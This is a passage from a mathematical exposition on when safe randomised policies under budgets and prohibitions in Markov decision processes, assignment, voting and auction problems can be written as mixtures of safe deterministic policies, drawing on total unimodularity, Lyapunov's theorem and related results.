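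### Why safe deterministic policies are hard to find

Choosing among the jobs is an instance of the knapsack problem, in which we want to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With n jobs there are 2ⁿ sets to consider. The problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a huge class of other problems, and nobody knows one. (An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

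Finding the best safe policy is much easier if the agent may randomise. The expected reward, the budgets and the flow equations are all linear in the occupation measure, so the problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. McMahan contrasts this with the deterministic case, where finding an optimal policy is NP-hard under a limit on expected cost and under most other popular constraints.

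Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, showed that finding an optimal deterministic policy under constraints is hard for expected discounted costs, because the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case of it. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

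A simple construction shows how a budget can encode the question. Let there be n towns, and let an agent start in one of them, its home. A stationary deterministic policy always takes the same road out of each town. The agent therefore either never returns home or returns every k steps, after visiting k different towns. The expected discounted number of visits to home is 1 if the agent never returns, and otherwise

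1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1/(1 − γᵏ).

This number is smaller for longer trips. Among policies that return home, its lowest value is 1/(1 − γⁿ), and only a round trip through all n towns attains it.

Now let each visit to home earn a reward of 1 and incur a cost of 1, and set the budget at 1/(1 − γⁿ). Any shorter round trip exceeds the budget. If a trip through all the towns exists, the best safe stationary deterministic policy follows one and earns a reward equal to the whole budget. Otherwise, the best such policy never returns home and earns only 1, or no safe one exists. So we could determine whether the trip exists by finding the best safe stationary deterministic policy.

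The argument requires stationary policies, because an agent with memory could take a different road on its second visit to a town, and so might return home every n steps without seeing every town. But memory doesn't remove the difficulty in general. In the knapsack example, nothing random happens before the agent chooses, so remembering earlier choices adds no new sets of jobs.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a stricter constraint, which requires the running total of the costs to stay within the budget at every step. It uses the knapsack problem to show that deciding whether a sufficiently good policy exists is NP-complete even with one state, two actions, and deterministic whole-number costs and rewards. Allowing randomness would not make the problem easier here, because a deterministic policy can always do as well as a randomised one.

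Finding an approximately optimal policy can be much easier than finding the best one. McMahan gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for deterministic policies. The user chooses how close to optimal the policy must be, and the running time is polynomial in the problem size and the required precision. Earlier schemes for limits on expected cost needed strong assumptions, such as a fixed number of steps. McMahan's scheme works for constraints that one can evaluate recursively over time and over the possible next states. These include limits on expected cost, limits that must hold on every possible history, and limits on the running total. McMahan says that whether such approximations were possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

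Approximation can still be hard when there are several budgets. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that when the running totals of two or more costs must each stay within a budget, finding any policy that satisfies all of the budgets is NP-hard. Accepting a lower reward doesn't help, because the policy must still satisfy every budget.

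## Constraints that every component of the mixture inherits

A budget limits only an average, so components that stay under it can make up for one that exceeds it. A prohibition requires some event, such as entering a forbidden state, to have probability 0. If one component enters the state with positive probability, the others can't compensate, because their probabilities of entering it can't be below 0.

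### Prohibitions

Let E be a set of histories that the agent must avoid. Suppose a mixture selects policy φ with probability w(φ), and an agent that follows φ produces a history in E with probability P(E | φ). Under the mixture, the probability of E is

Σ w(φ) P(E | φ).

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is 0 only if P(E | φ) = 0 for every policy φ with positive weight. The trajectory distributions that satisfy the prohibition form a face of the set of all trajectory distributions, because a mixture satisfies it only if every component with positive weight does.

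If the lottery spreads its probability continuously, the same argument shows that *almost every* component obeys the prohibition, meaning that the components that violate it have total probability 0. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a and b by tossing a fair coin at every step, forever, and is prohibited from choosing b every time. It obeys with probability 1. The corresponding lottery over sequences includes "always b" but gives it probability 0, so we can delete that sequence without changing the agent's behaviour.

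By Feinberg's theorem, every policy has the same trajectory distribution as some mixture of deterministic policies, provided these may use memory. If the original policy obeys a prohibition, the deterministic policies in the mixture can be chosen so that each obeys it too. This holds even when the safe set isn't compact, as in the earlier example of the operator who had to shut the machine down eventually.

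In a finite discounted process, stationary policies are enough if the prohibition rules out particular states or actions and only the occupation measure has to match. The forbidden entries of m must be 0, which picks out a face of the polytope. The corners of a face are also corners of the whole polytope, so they belong to stationary deterministic policies. (The edge test from the previous section gives the same answer, because no policy can have a cost below 0.)

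We can impose countably many prohibitions at once, since a countable union of events of probability 0 also has probability 0. With uncountably many, the argument can fail. For example, the coin-tossing agent gives probability 0 to each infinite sequence of actions, but every deterministic policy in its lottery gives probability 1 to one of them.

Components also inherit a nonzero bound if it is the lowest value that any policy can achieve. Suppose a fault occurs with probability at least 0.1 whatever the agent does. A policy that keeps it at exactly 0.1 can only be a mixture of policies that do the same, because none can go below 0.1 to offset one that goes above. If the limit is 0.11, a mixture can meet it even when one of its components doesn't. For example, a lottery could select a policy with fault probability 0.2 one time in ten and a policy with fault probability 0.1 otherwise.

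### A limit on every run

"The total cost must be at most b on every run" is also a prohibition, if we ignore runs that together have probability 0. The forbidden event is that the total exceeds b.

Suppose each run of the machine costs 1, there is no discounting, and the total may never exceed 2. One safe operator tosses a fair coin before each run, shuts the machine down on tails, and always shuts it down after the second run. This policy is a mixture of "shut down at once", "run once" and "run twice", with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and all three are safe. Without the cap of two runs, the same operator would run the machine once on average but exceed the limit with probability 1/8.

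The deterministic components may have to depend on how much of the limit has been used so far. If we include this running total in the state, the limit becomes a ban on certain states, and stationary policies can satisfy it.

Randomising can't raise the best expected reward under such a limit. A mixture's expected reward is the average of its components' rewards, so some safe component earns at least as much as the mixture. This explains why the best safe deterministic policy earns as much as any safe randomised one in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In the earlier example with three jobs, an agent that may never spend more than 10 can earn at most 27, with or without randomness.

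Allowing a small chance of failure brings back the problem with budgets. If the total may exceed b with probability 0.05, a lottery can meet the requirement even if one time in twenty it selects a policy that is certain to exceed b.

### Randomised algorithms

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between kinds of randomised algorithm. Fixing the random bits that a randomised algorithm uses makes it deterministic, so the algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic ones.

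Some randomised algorithms have probability 0 of giving a wrong answer on any input, and chance affects only how long they take. There are only countably many inputs, so almost every choice of random bits gives a deterministic algorithm that is right on all of them. But these deterministic algorithms do not inherit the expected running time. Quicksort sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around a randomly chosen entry, and is fast on average for every list. If we fix the random choices in advance, some lists will make it slow.

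Other randomised algorithms may err with probability at most 1/3 on each input. Suppose there are three inputs and three deterministic algorithms, each wrong on a different input. Picking one of the algorithms uniformly at random gives an error probability of exactly 1/3 on every input, which meets the guarantee. A deterministic algorithm errs on a given input with probability 0 or 1, so it meets the guarantee only if it never errs. Each of the three errs on one input, so none of them meets it.

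The guarantee implies that if we draw the input from any fixed distribution, the components' average probability of error is at most 1/3, so at least one component has an error probability of at most 1/3.

We can also lower the error by running the algorithm several times and taking the majority answer. Once the probability of error is below 1/N on each of N inputs, a randomly selected component errs on fewer than one input on average, so some component must be right on all N. Other components of the mixture may still err on some inputs.

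### Limits with whole-number corners

A set of ordinary budgets can also have only deterministic corners if the budgets fit together in the right way. Suppose an agent sees red, green or blue with equal probability, then chooses a or b once. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities that it chooses b after each colour. A policy is deterministic if all three numbers are 0 or 1. We impose two limits:

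x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1
x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

Each constraint limits how often the agent chooses b after one of two colours. The policy (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) satisfies both constraints, and it is an equal mixture of two safe deterministic policies: "b only after green" and "b after red or blue".

If we add the limit x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1, a safe deterministic policy can choose b after at most one colour, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at most 1 for any mixture of such policies. The policy (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), a randomised corner of the safe set, still meets every limit, but its sum is 3/2, so it is not such a mixture.

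To detect the problem, we write the coefficients of the three limits as a matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green and blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Its determinant is 2. A matrix is totally unimodular if every square matrix formed by deleting rows and columns has determinant 0, 1 or −1. The first two rows pass this test, but all three together fail. Alan Hoffman and Joseph Kruskal proved in 1956 that if the matrix is totally unimodular and the limits are whole numbers, every corner has whole-number coordinates. Budish, Che and colleagues (2012) use this result in *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*.

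The reason is Cramer's rule. With d variables, a corner is the only solution of d of the limits when we treat them as equations. Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as a whole number divided by the determinant of those equations. If the determinant is 1 or −1, the result is a whole number. In the example with three limits it is 2, which is where the halves come from. (The conditions that each xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 don't affect total unimodularity.)

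If the objective is linear, some optimal point is a corner, so total unimodularity also implies that the agent does not need to randomise. *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2024) proves a similar result for auctions in which each bidder has finitely many possible values. If the constraints on what the seller can allocate are totally unimodular, some optimal auction allocates without randomness.

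The method works best for one-off decisions, especially assigning objects to people. It is less useful for the flow equations of a Markov decision process, because the discount factor and transition probabilities are usually fractions.

### Assigning objects to people

Suppose three workers are to receive one task each, with these probabilities:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
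| Worker 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Worker 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each row and each column adds up to 1, so on average each worker gets one task and each task goes to one worker. But if the workers drew their tasks independently, two might draw the same one. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table can be produced by a lottery over assignments in which every worker gets exactly one task and every task goes to one worker. Here the lottery gives workers 1, 2 and 3 tasks 1, 2 and 3 respectively with probability 1/4, tasks 2, 1 and 3 with probability 1/2, and tasks 1, 3 and 2 with probability 1/4.

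To prove the theorem, suppose some entry of the table is strictly between 0 and 1. Its row adds up to 1, so the row contains another such entry, and that entry's column contains a third. If we keep alternating between rows and columns, we eventually close a loop. We can then add a small amount to every second entry of the loop and subtract it from the others without changing any row or column total. We can also swap the additions and subtractions, and the original table is the average of the two results. A table with a fractional entry is therefore never an extreme point.

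*Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) extends the theorem to tables with further quotas, each of which sets a whole-number minimum and maximum on the sum of some group of entries. In one of the paper's examples, four students apply to three schools. The first school has two seats and must admit exactly one of students 1 and 2, and the other schools have one seat each.

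Their condition is that we can sort these groups into two families so that any two groups in the same family are either disjoint or nested. In the school example, the rows form one family. The other contains the columns and the pair of entries for students 1 and 2 at the first school, which lies inside a column. Quotas on such groups give a totally unimodular matrix, so any random assignment that meets the quotas on average is a lottery over assignments that each meet them.

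A quota that cuts across both rows and columns can break the condition. Suppose two workers split two tasks, each worker getting either task with probability 1/2, and at most one worker may get the task matching their number. The expected number of matches is 1, so the random assignment meets the quota on average. But every actual assignment has either two matches or none. Only the assignment with none is permitted, so no lottery over permitted assignments gives each worker an even chance of either task. The constraints for worker 1's row, task 2's column and the new quota form the same matrix with determinant 2 as before.

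Budish and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient when people and objects both have their usual quotas. If the groups do not fit into two such families, there are whole-number quotas and a random assignment that meets them only on average. Pycia and Ünver (2014), in *Decomposing Random Mechanisms*, point out that the condition's necessity depends on the type of quota, and that some other requirements pass to the components without satisfying it.

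Adding a quota can also improve the lottery without changing the table. Budish and colleagues describe two people who divide four objects and rank them in the same order. Each person gets each object with probability 1/2. One lottery with these probabilities gives one person the two best objects and the other the two worst. Each person gets one of the two best objects on average, so we can add a quota that each must get exactly one of them. The new lottery keeps the same probabilities and never leaves anyone with the two worst objects.

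### Rules that ask people for their preferences

So far the probabilities have been fixed, but in voting and many assignment problems they depend on the rankings people report. A mechanism is a rule that turns these reports into outcomes. Pycia and Ünver ask which properties of a random mechanism also hold for the deterministic mechanisms when we write it as a lottery over them.

One property that the components inherit is individual rationality, which means that nobody does worse than with their outside option. For a random mechanism, Pycia and Ünver require the outcome to be at least as good in the sense of stochastic dominance, so for every outcome, the chance of getting something at least that good must be at least as high as under the outside option. Because the outside option is certain, this requirement prohibits any chance of getting something worse. Pycia and Ünver use total unimodularity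 to prove that the components inherit individual rationality in voting, matching and the allocation of objects.

A random mechanism is strategyproof if lying never raises a person's chance of getting their favourite outcome, one of their top two, one of their top three, and so on. Pycia and Ünver show that the deterministic components of a strategyproof random mechanism may not be strategyproof, even when there is only one person.

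For example, suppose there are three outcomes and a mechanism gives one person their first or second choice with probability 1/2 each. Lying can only replace one of these with the third choice, so the mechanism is strategyproof. A deterministic strategyproof mechanism for one person works like a fixed menu from which the person gets their favourite item. If a lottery over such menus reproduced our mechanism, every menu in it would need at least two items, because a menu with only one would sometimes give the person their last choice. When the ranking is x, y, z, the only remaining menu that gives y is {y, z}, so its probability must be 1/2. By the same argument, {x, y} and {x, z} must also have probability 1/2 each. The three probabilities would add up to 3/2, so no such lottery exists.

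At each report, the rule gives an even lottery over two outcomes, which is easy to decompose on its own. Decomposing the whole rule is harder because strategyproofness depends on how the outcomes of different reports compare, so the lotteries must be split in a way that makes each resulting deterministic rule strategyproof.

### The deterministic extreme point property

In social choice theory, a convex set of rules has the deterministic extreme point property if all its extreme points are deterministic. Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023) use this definition in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* and note that the set of all strategyproof voting rules lacks the property.

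The answer changes if we also require ex post efficiency, which rules out any outcome that could be changed to make someone better off and no one worse off. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three alternatives and no restriction on voters' rankings, every strategyproof and ex post efficient voting rule is a random dictatorship. Such a rule picks a voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopts that voter's first choice. It is therefore a mixture of dictatorships, each of which is deterministic, strategyproof and efficient.

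In voting, ex post efficiency prohibits certain outcomes, so the efficient strategyproof rules form a face of the set of all strategyproof rules. By Gibbard's theorem, every corner of this face is deterministic. The mechanism that gives its only voter their first or second choice is not on this face, because the voter would always prefer the first choice.

The property also holds for some restricted kinds of preferences. Pycia and Ünver prove that strategyproofness and unanimity together pass to the components when preferences are single-peaked, which means the alternatives lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. (A rule is unanimous if it adopts an alternative that everyone ranks first.) The constraints here are not totally unimodular, so total unimodularity is sufficient but not necessary. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super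 Condorcet Domains* (2023) proves a similar result for strategyproof rules under which every alternative can win, in elections where some alternative always beats every other in a majority vote.

A small change in the number of people or alternatives can determine whether every random rule is a mixture of deterministic ones. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies rules that select a shortlist. In one version, people judge a shortlist by the average value of the alternatives on it. The deterministic rules that are unanimous and strategyproof then shortlist the favourites of one or two fixed people. Every random rule with these properties is a mixture of such deterministic rules if there are at most three people or at least four alternatives. With four or more people and exactly three alternatives,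 some random rules are not.

### Random assignment

Brandt and colleagues examine the same property for rules that assign n houses to n people based on their rankings of the houses. They prove that when n is at least 3, the set of strategyproof and ex post efficient rules has some extreme points that are not deterministic.

They found a counterexample for n = 3 by computer. The conditions define a polytope, and the program maximised randomly chosen linear functions over it until it reached a corner with fractional entries. The rule at that corner uses only the probabilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For example, suppose person 1 ranks the houses 1, 2, 3, person 2 ranks them 1, 3, 2, and person 3 ranks them 2, 1, 3. The rule then gives these probabilities:

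| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Person 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, this table is a lottery over ordinary assignments. The same is true for every other set of rankings, but these lotteries cannot be combined into one lottery over strategyproof and efficient deterministic rules. For larger n, Brandt and colleagues let the first n − 3 people choose houses in a fixed order and apply the three-person rule to the remaining three.

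Random serial dictatorship puts people in a random order and lets each in turn take their favourite remaining house. It is strategyproof and ex post efficient, and it gives the same probabilities to people with the same ranking. Researchers had long asked whether any other rule has all three properties. If the extreme points had been deterministic, they could have answered this by studying only deterministic rules and averaging each one over every permutation of people's roles.

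*The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) has since completed the answer. Random serial dictatorship is the only rule with all three properties when there are at most three people, whatever the number of houses, and when there are four people and four houses. In all other cases there are alternatives. It is therefore the only such rule for three people and three houses, even though some extreme points in that case are randomised if the equal-treatment condition is dropped.

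In assignment problems, efficiency rules out whole assignments, and we can't always check it from a table of each person's chances of getting each house. Brandt and colleagues give an example with four people. Persons 1 and 2 like house 1 best and house 2 second, while persons 3 and 4 have the opposite preference. Persons 1 and 2 each get house 2 with probability 1/2, persons 3 and 4 each get house 1 with probability 1/2, and everyone gets houses 3 and 4 with probability 1/4 each. Each person could receive any of their possible houses in some efficient assignment. But every efficient assignment gives house 1 to person 1 or 2, or house 2 to person 3 or 4. The table gives both zero probability, so it is not a lottery over efficient assignments.

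### Envy

Some fairness properties of a mixture can't hold in every component. If two people rank the items the same way, one must envy the other in any deterministic assignment. A random assignment can still be envy-free in advance, meaning that each person's chances are at least as good, by their own ranking, as anyone else's.

Lotteries that give each person the same chance of each object can differ in how often one person envies another. *Envy-Free Decompositions of Random Assignments* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes three people who all prefer a to b and b to c, and who each get each object with probability 1/3. One lottery selects evenly among three assignments, in which persons 1, 2 and 3 receive (a, b, c), (b, c, a) or (c, a, b). Person 2 then envies person 1 with probability 2/3. In an even lottery over all six possible assignments, each person envies each other person with probability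 1/2.

In any assignment, the number of people a person envies equals the number of objects they prefer to their own. The sum of their envy probabilities therefore depends only on their own chances of getting each object, so lotteries that give them the same chances also give the same sum. In the lottery over three assignments, person 2 envies person 1 with probability 2/3 and person 3 with probability 1/3, while in the lottery over all six, both probabilities are 1/2. If the random assignment is envy-free in advance, a person's average envy probability is at most 1/2, but a poor choice of lottery can concentrate the envy on one pair.

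Earlier work by Kawase and colleagues showed that a lottery keeping every pair at or below 1/2 always exists for up to three people, or when people have at most two different rankings. In September 2026, Li and colleagues proved the same for four people. They showed that the worst cases are extreme points of the set of envy-free random assignments, and used a computer to find a suitable lottery for each of the 26,927 extreme points. They also proved it for five people with at most four different rankings, which required checking about 216 million extreme points. They conjecture that such a lottery always exists for any number of people.

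Standard ways of choosing the lottery don't always keep envy probabilities low. One method repeatedly removes the assignment that can have the largest weight, and with n people it can produce envy probabilities close to (n − 1)/n, the worst possible value. Choosing the lottery with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible, fails for some groups of four. In one example it gives an envy probability of 25/48, although another lottery keeps every envy probability at or below 7/16. For random assignments that are not envy-free in advance, deciding whether a suitable lottery exists is NP-complete.

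### Components that break a limit by a bounded amount

When the components can't all meet a limit, we may still be able to keep each one close to it. Suppose an agent accepts each of ten jobs with probability 1/2, every job costs 1, and the budget is 5. A lottery between accepting all the jobs and accepting none has components that cost 10 and 0. A better lottery selects only sets of five jobs, so every component costs 5.

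If the jobs have different costs, we can number them in decreasing order of cost, so that c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ cₙ. For each k, we require the number of accepted jobs among the first k to equal its expected value, rounded down or up. If the expected number is 3.5, for example, the actual number must be 3 or 4. The groups of jobs are nested, so the constraint matrix is totally unimodular. Since the limits are whole numbers and the original policy meets them on average, the policy is a lottery over sets of jobs that each meet them.

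The total cost of a set is the sum over k of (cₖ − cₖ₊₁) times the number of accepted jobs among the first k, where cₙ₊₁ is 0. Rounding raises each of these counts by less than 1, so it raises the total cost by less than the sum of the differences cₖ − cₖ₊₁, which is c₁. Every component's cost is therefore less than the policy's expected cost plus c₁, the cost of the most expensive job.

*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) uses the same kind of rounding to divide indivisible goods fairly. This rounding ensures that each person's actual bundle is worth at least its expected value minus the value of their most valuable good. But a single good can be worth as much as a person's whole fair share, so that guarantee may be worthless. The mechanism therefore allocates the most valuable goods separately and compensates people who receive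 none of them. Two nested families of limits keep the number of people who need compensation within one of its expected value, so there are always enough goods to compensate them all.

Every allocation the lottery can select gives each person at least 1/6 of their truncated proportional share, which is an equal share of the total value after capping the value of any single good. With m goods and n people, the lottery needs at most m(n − 1) + 1 allocations. Truthfulness holds only on average. A lie may benefit a person in a particular draw, but it can't raise their expected value.

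Less is possible when the quotas do not fit into two nested families. *Constrained Serial Rule on the Full Preference Domain* (Shende, 2020) reports that Akbarpour and Nikzad have shown how to implement random assignments approximately under more general constraints of this kind.

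## Environments with enough chance or agents with enough memory

A budget creates randomised corners because changing a deterministic policy's action in one state can make its expected cost jump from below the limit to above it. If every single state has probability 0, changing the action in one state doesn't affect the expected cost, so we can avoid the jump and approach the limit gradually by changing the action in more and more states. An agent with memory can also avoid the jump by taking different actions on different visits to the same state.

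### Splitting a continuum of cases

In the one-decision example, the costly action costs 1 and the budget is 0.3. Suppose the agent sees a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, before it chooses. The rule "take the costly action if x is below 0.3" is deterministic and has an expected cost of 0.3, the same as an agent that ignores x and takes the costly action with probability 0.3.

The rule may have to match the randomising agent's reward as well as its cost. If the costly action earns a reward of x, the randomising agent earns 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15 on average. The rule earns only 0.045, because it takes the costly action where the reward is low. A different rule, which takes the costly action if x is between 0.35 and 0.65, matches both, with a cost of 0.3 and a reward of 0.15.

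Aleksei Lyapunov's convexity theorem of 1940 implies that such a rule exists for any finite list of quantities. The theorem applies to finitely many finite measures without atoms, where an atom is a set of positive measure that we cannot split into two parts of positive measure. Each set of cases has a list of its values under these measures, and the theorem states that the possible lists form a compact convex set. The empty set gives a list of zeros and the set of all cases gives the full amounts, so by convexity some set of cases contains exactly 30% of every measure.

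A deterministic rule can match any finite number of the randomising agent's totals, but not its whole occupation measure. Matching the whole measure would require a set of numbers that fills, say, exactly 30% of every interval. No such set exists, because almost every point of a set with positive length lies in small intervals that the set fills almost completely.

### Matching every total with one deterministic policy

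Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) extended this from one decision to whole processes in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. They call a model atomless if no single state, other than the end state, has positive probability at the start or after any transition. If the model is also uniformly absorbing and the rewards are bounded, for every policy there is a stationary deterministic policy with the same performance vector. Discounted processes are a special case.

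If the performance vector includes the expected reward and all the budgeted costs, then every safe policy has a safe deterministic counterpart with the same expected reward. With atoms, however, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau needed mixtures of up to d + 1 deterministic policies to match d totals.

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the one-step case with finitely many actions in 1950, using Lyapunov's theorem. For longer processes, one can remove the randomness one step at a time, but the resulting policy may depend on the step number. Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved this step-dependent version in the early 2000s. A stationary policy has to use the same rule at every step, so a change meant for step 3 also affects step 4.

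For a single total, the proof connects two deterministic policies by a continuous path. Suppose the total is below the target under φ and above it under ψ. We arrange the states along a line and switch from φ to ψ in a growing share of them. A small increase in this share affects only states that the agent is unlikely to visit in the first steps, and uniform absorption limits the effect of all later steps. The total therefore changes continuously and equals the target at some point on the path.

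With several totals, a path from φ to ψ may miss the target, so Feinberg and Piunovskiy use induction on the number of totals. To reach a target between the performance vectors of φ and ψ, they let the agent choose freely between the two policies' actions in each state, then force it to follow ψ in a growing share of the states. The set of attainable vectors shrinks continuously until only ψ's vector remains, so at some stage the target lies on the set's boundary, where it is optimal for some weighted sum of the totals. If the agent uses only actions that are optimal for this sum, the sum is fixed and one total follows from the others, which leaves a problem with one total fewer.

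Both the initial distribution and the transitions have to be atomless. If the agent sees x but makes its choice in a single later state, that state is an atom. As in the red and green example, the agent then needs memory or, equivalently, a later state that includes x.

### Deterministic corners under a budget

To show that a safe policy is a mixture of safe deterministic ones, we need to know the extreme points of the safe set, not only that totals can be matched. In models with atoms, these extreme points can be mixtures of several deterministic policies. In their paper on the Feinberg–Piunovskiy theorem, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that this does not happen in atomless models. If we fix the values of finitely many expected totals, the extreme points of the set of occupation measures with those values are exactly the ones that come from stationary deterministic policies.

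One direction is easy, because stationary deterministic policies remain extreme points when constraints remove other policies.

For the other direction, suppose a stationary policy randomises in a set of states that the agent visits with positive probability. Then there is some step N at which the agent is in this set with positive probability. We construct two new policies that differ from the original only at that step:

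1. In each state of the set, choose a small shift in the action probabilities that we can make in either direction.
2. For any part of the set, calculate how much the shift would change each of the fixed totals, including its effects on later steps. These changes are measures without atoms, although some of their values may be negative.
3. Use Lyapunov's theorem to split the set into two halves with equal effects on every total.
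4. Let one new policy make the shift in the first half and the opposite shift in the second. Let the other new policy do the reverse.

The effects of the two halves cancel, so both new policies have the required totals. Their occupation measures differ and average to the original one, so the original is not an extreme point.

For example, suppose the agent sees x and takes the costly action with probability 0.3, and we want to keep its cost of 0.3 and its reward of 0.15. One new policy takes the costly action with probability 0.4 when x is between 1/4 and 3/4 and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The other swaps these probabilities. The middle half of the interval contains half of the cases and half of the total reward, so both policies have the same cost and reward as the original.

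The theorem is about fixed expected costs, but it extends to budgets in the same way as Dubins' theorem, because an extreme point of the safe set is also extreme among the occupation measures with exactly the same expected costs. In an atomless absorbing model with finitely many budgets, the extreme points of the safe set are therefore exactly the safe stationary deterministic policies.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also use their theorem to give a new proof of Feinberg and Piunovskiy's result. As in their proof for models with atoms, they pick an extreme point of the set of occupation measures with the required totals, and in an atomless model this point is deterministic.

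### From safe corners to safe mixtures

To apply Krein–Milman or Choquet, we also need the safe set to be compact. It is compact if the process is uniformly absorbing and satisfies the strong conditions described earlier (each state has a compact action set, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action), and if the costs are bounded and vary continuously with the action. The continuity requirements hold automatically when each state has finitely many actions, so discounting and bounded costs are then sufficient.

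The costs may still jump from one state to the next, for instance at the edge of a forbidden zone, because Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove compactness for a notion of convergence, the weak-strong topology, that requires continuity only in the action. Choquet's theorem also needs a distance function. Ordinary weak convergence has one if the state space is a Borel space, as almost any set of states described by real numbers is. On a compact set of occupation measures, weak and weak-strong convergence coincide. *Further remarks on absorbing Markov decision processes* (2024) similarly shows that, for processes with a given initial state, the same sequences of occupation measures converge in both senses.

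Under these conditions, the occupation measure of every safe policy is a mixture of the occupation measures of safe stationary deterministic policies, so the answer to the third opening question is yes. By Choquet's theorem, the mixture is exact, but it may need infinitely many policies.

In the earlier example of an agent that takes b with probability x, we found a lottery that draws a threshold uniformly and takes b whenever x is at least the threshold. If b costs 1 and the budget is 1/2, the agent is safe, but every threshold below 1/2 gives an unsafe rule. The theorem guarantees another lottery without unsafe rules. We can build one by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1:

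- If u is below 1/2, take b whenever x is at least 1/2.
- Otherwise, take b whenever x is above u or lies between 1 − u and 1/2.

Each of these rules takes b in exactly half of all cases, so each has a cost of 1/2. Together they also take b with the right probability at each x. At x = 0.2, for example, the agent takes b exactly when u is at least 0.8, which happens with probability 0.2.

The answer is also yes for trajectory distributions if the deterministic policies may use memory. The proof is almost the same, except that we split a set of histories instead of a set of states. The distribution over histories has no atoms either, because each history includes the current state.

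With infinitely many budgets, a safe randomised agent may not be a mixture of safe deterministic ones. Suppose the agent with the uniform x may take the costly action in at most 30% of the cases in every interval, however short. Taking it with probability 0.3 for every x satisfies all these limits. A deterministic rule satisfies them only if it takes the action with probability 0, because any set of positive length almost fills some short interval.

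### A thousand requests

Finite processes have atoms, but small atoms make little difference. Suppose an agent receives one of 1,000 equally likely requests, chooses one of several responses, and the process ends. With one budget, an extreme safe policy randomises on at most one request, and only between two responses. If the agent always chooses whichever of the two uses less of the budget, the policy becomes deterministic, stays safe, and behaves differently in at most 0.1% of cases.

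For example, suppose a full answer has cost 1 and reward 1, a refusal has cost 0 and reward 0, and the budget is 0.3005. One of the best safe policies answers 300 of the requests, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to answer one more, and refuses the rest. Always refusing that one request instead lowers the expected reward from 0.3005 to 0.3.

Any other safe policy is a mixture of extreme safe policies, so we can treat it in the same way. Choosing the safer response in each extreme policy gives a mixture of safe deterministic policies that behaves like the original in at least 99.9% of cases.

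With K budgets, an extreme safe policy randomises on at most K requests. A response that uses less of one budget may use more of another, so we need a response, such as a refusal, that uses no more of any budget than the other responses do. Giving this response to the randomised requests changes behaviour in at most K out of 1,000 cases.

Each request contributes d numbers to a policy's totals. The Shapley–Folkman lemma, a result about sums of many sets, implies that we can match any policy's totals exactly while randomising on at most d requests. For a reward and one cost, d is 2, so two requests are enough.

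How much the agent's behaviour can change when the randomness is removed depends on the probability of the most likely request, not the number of requests. If one request makes up 40% of the traffic, the behaviour may change in up to 40% of cases. A sensor with 65,536 equally likely readings is not atomless, but with one budget the change is at most about 0.0015%.

In longer processes, having many states does not help if the agent randomises in a state it visits in every run. An agent with memory may still be able to avoid randomising there.

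### Schedules instead of coins

In the earlier process with γ = 1/2, action a costs 1 and returns to the only state, while action b is free and ends the episode. With a budget of 2/3, the only safe deterministic policy was "always b". Now suppose b returns to the same state too. An agent that alternates between the two actions, starting with b, costs

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3,

which is exactly the budget.

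This also works with n actions that all return to the same state, provided γ is at least 1 − 1/n. Suppose we want each action to account for a given share of the expected discounted total. The next step accounts for a share of 1 − γ, which is at most 1/n. The n target shares add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or more and can cover that step. The agent takes that action, and we subtract 1 − γ from its share. We then divide all the shares by γ so that they add up to 1 again, and repeat.

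No action ever exceeds its share, and the unassigned part of the total after t steps is γᵗ, which shrinks to 0, so the schedule has exactly the occupation measure we wanted. For two actions, the condition is γ ≥ 1/2, and a deterministic schedule can then meet any attainable budget exactly. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin used schedules of this kind in 1991 to show that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game don't need a shared lottery.

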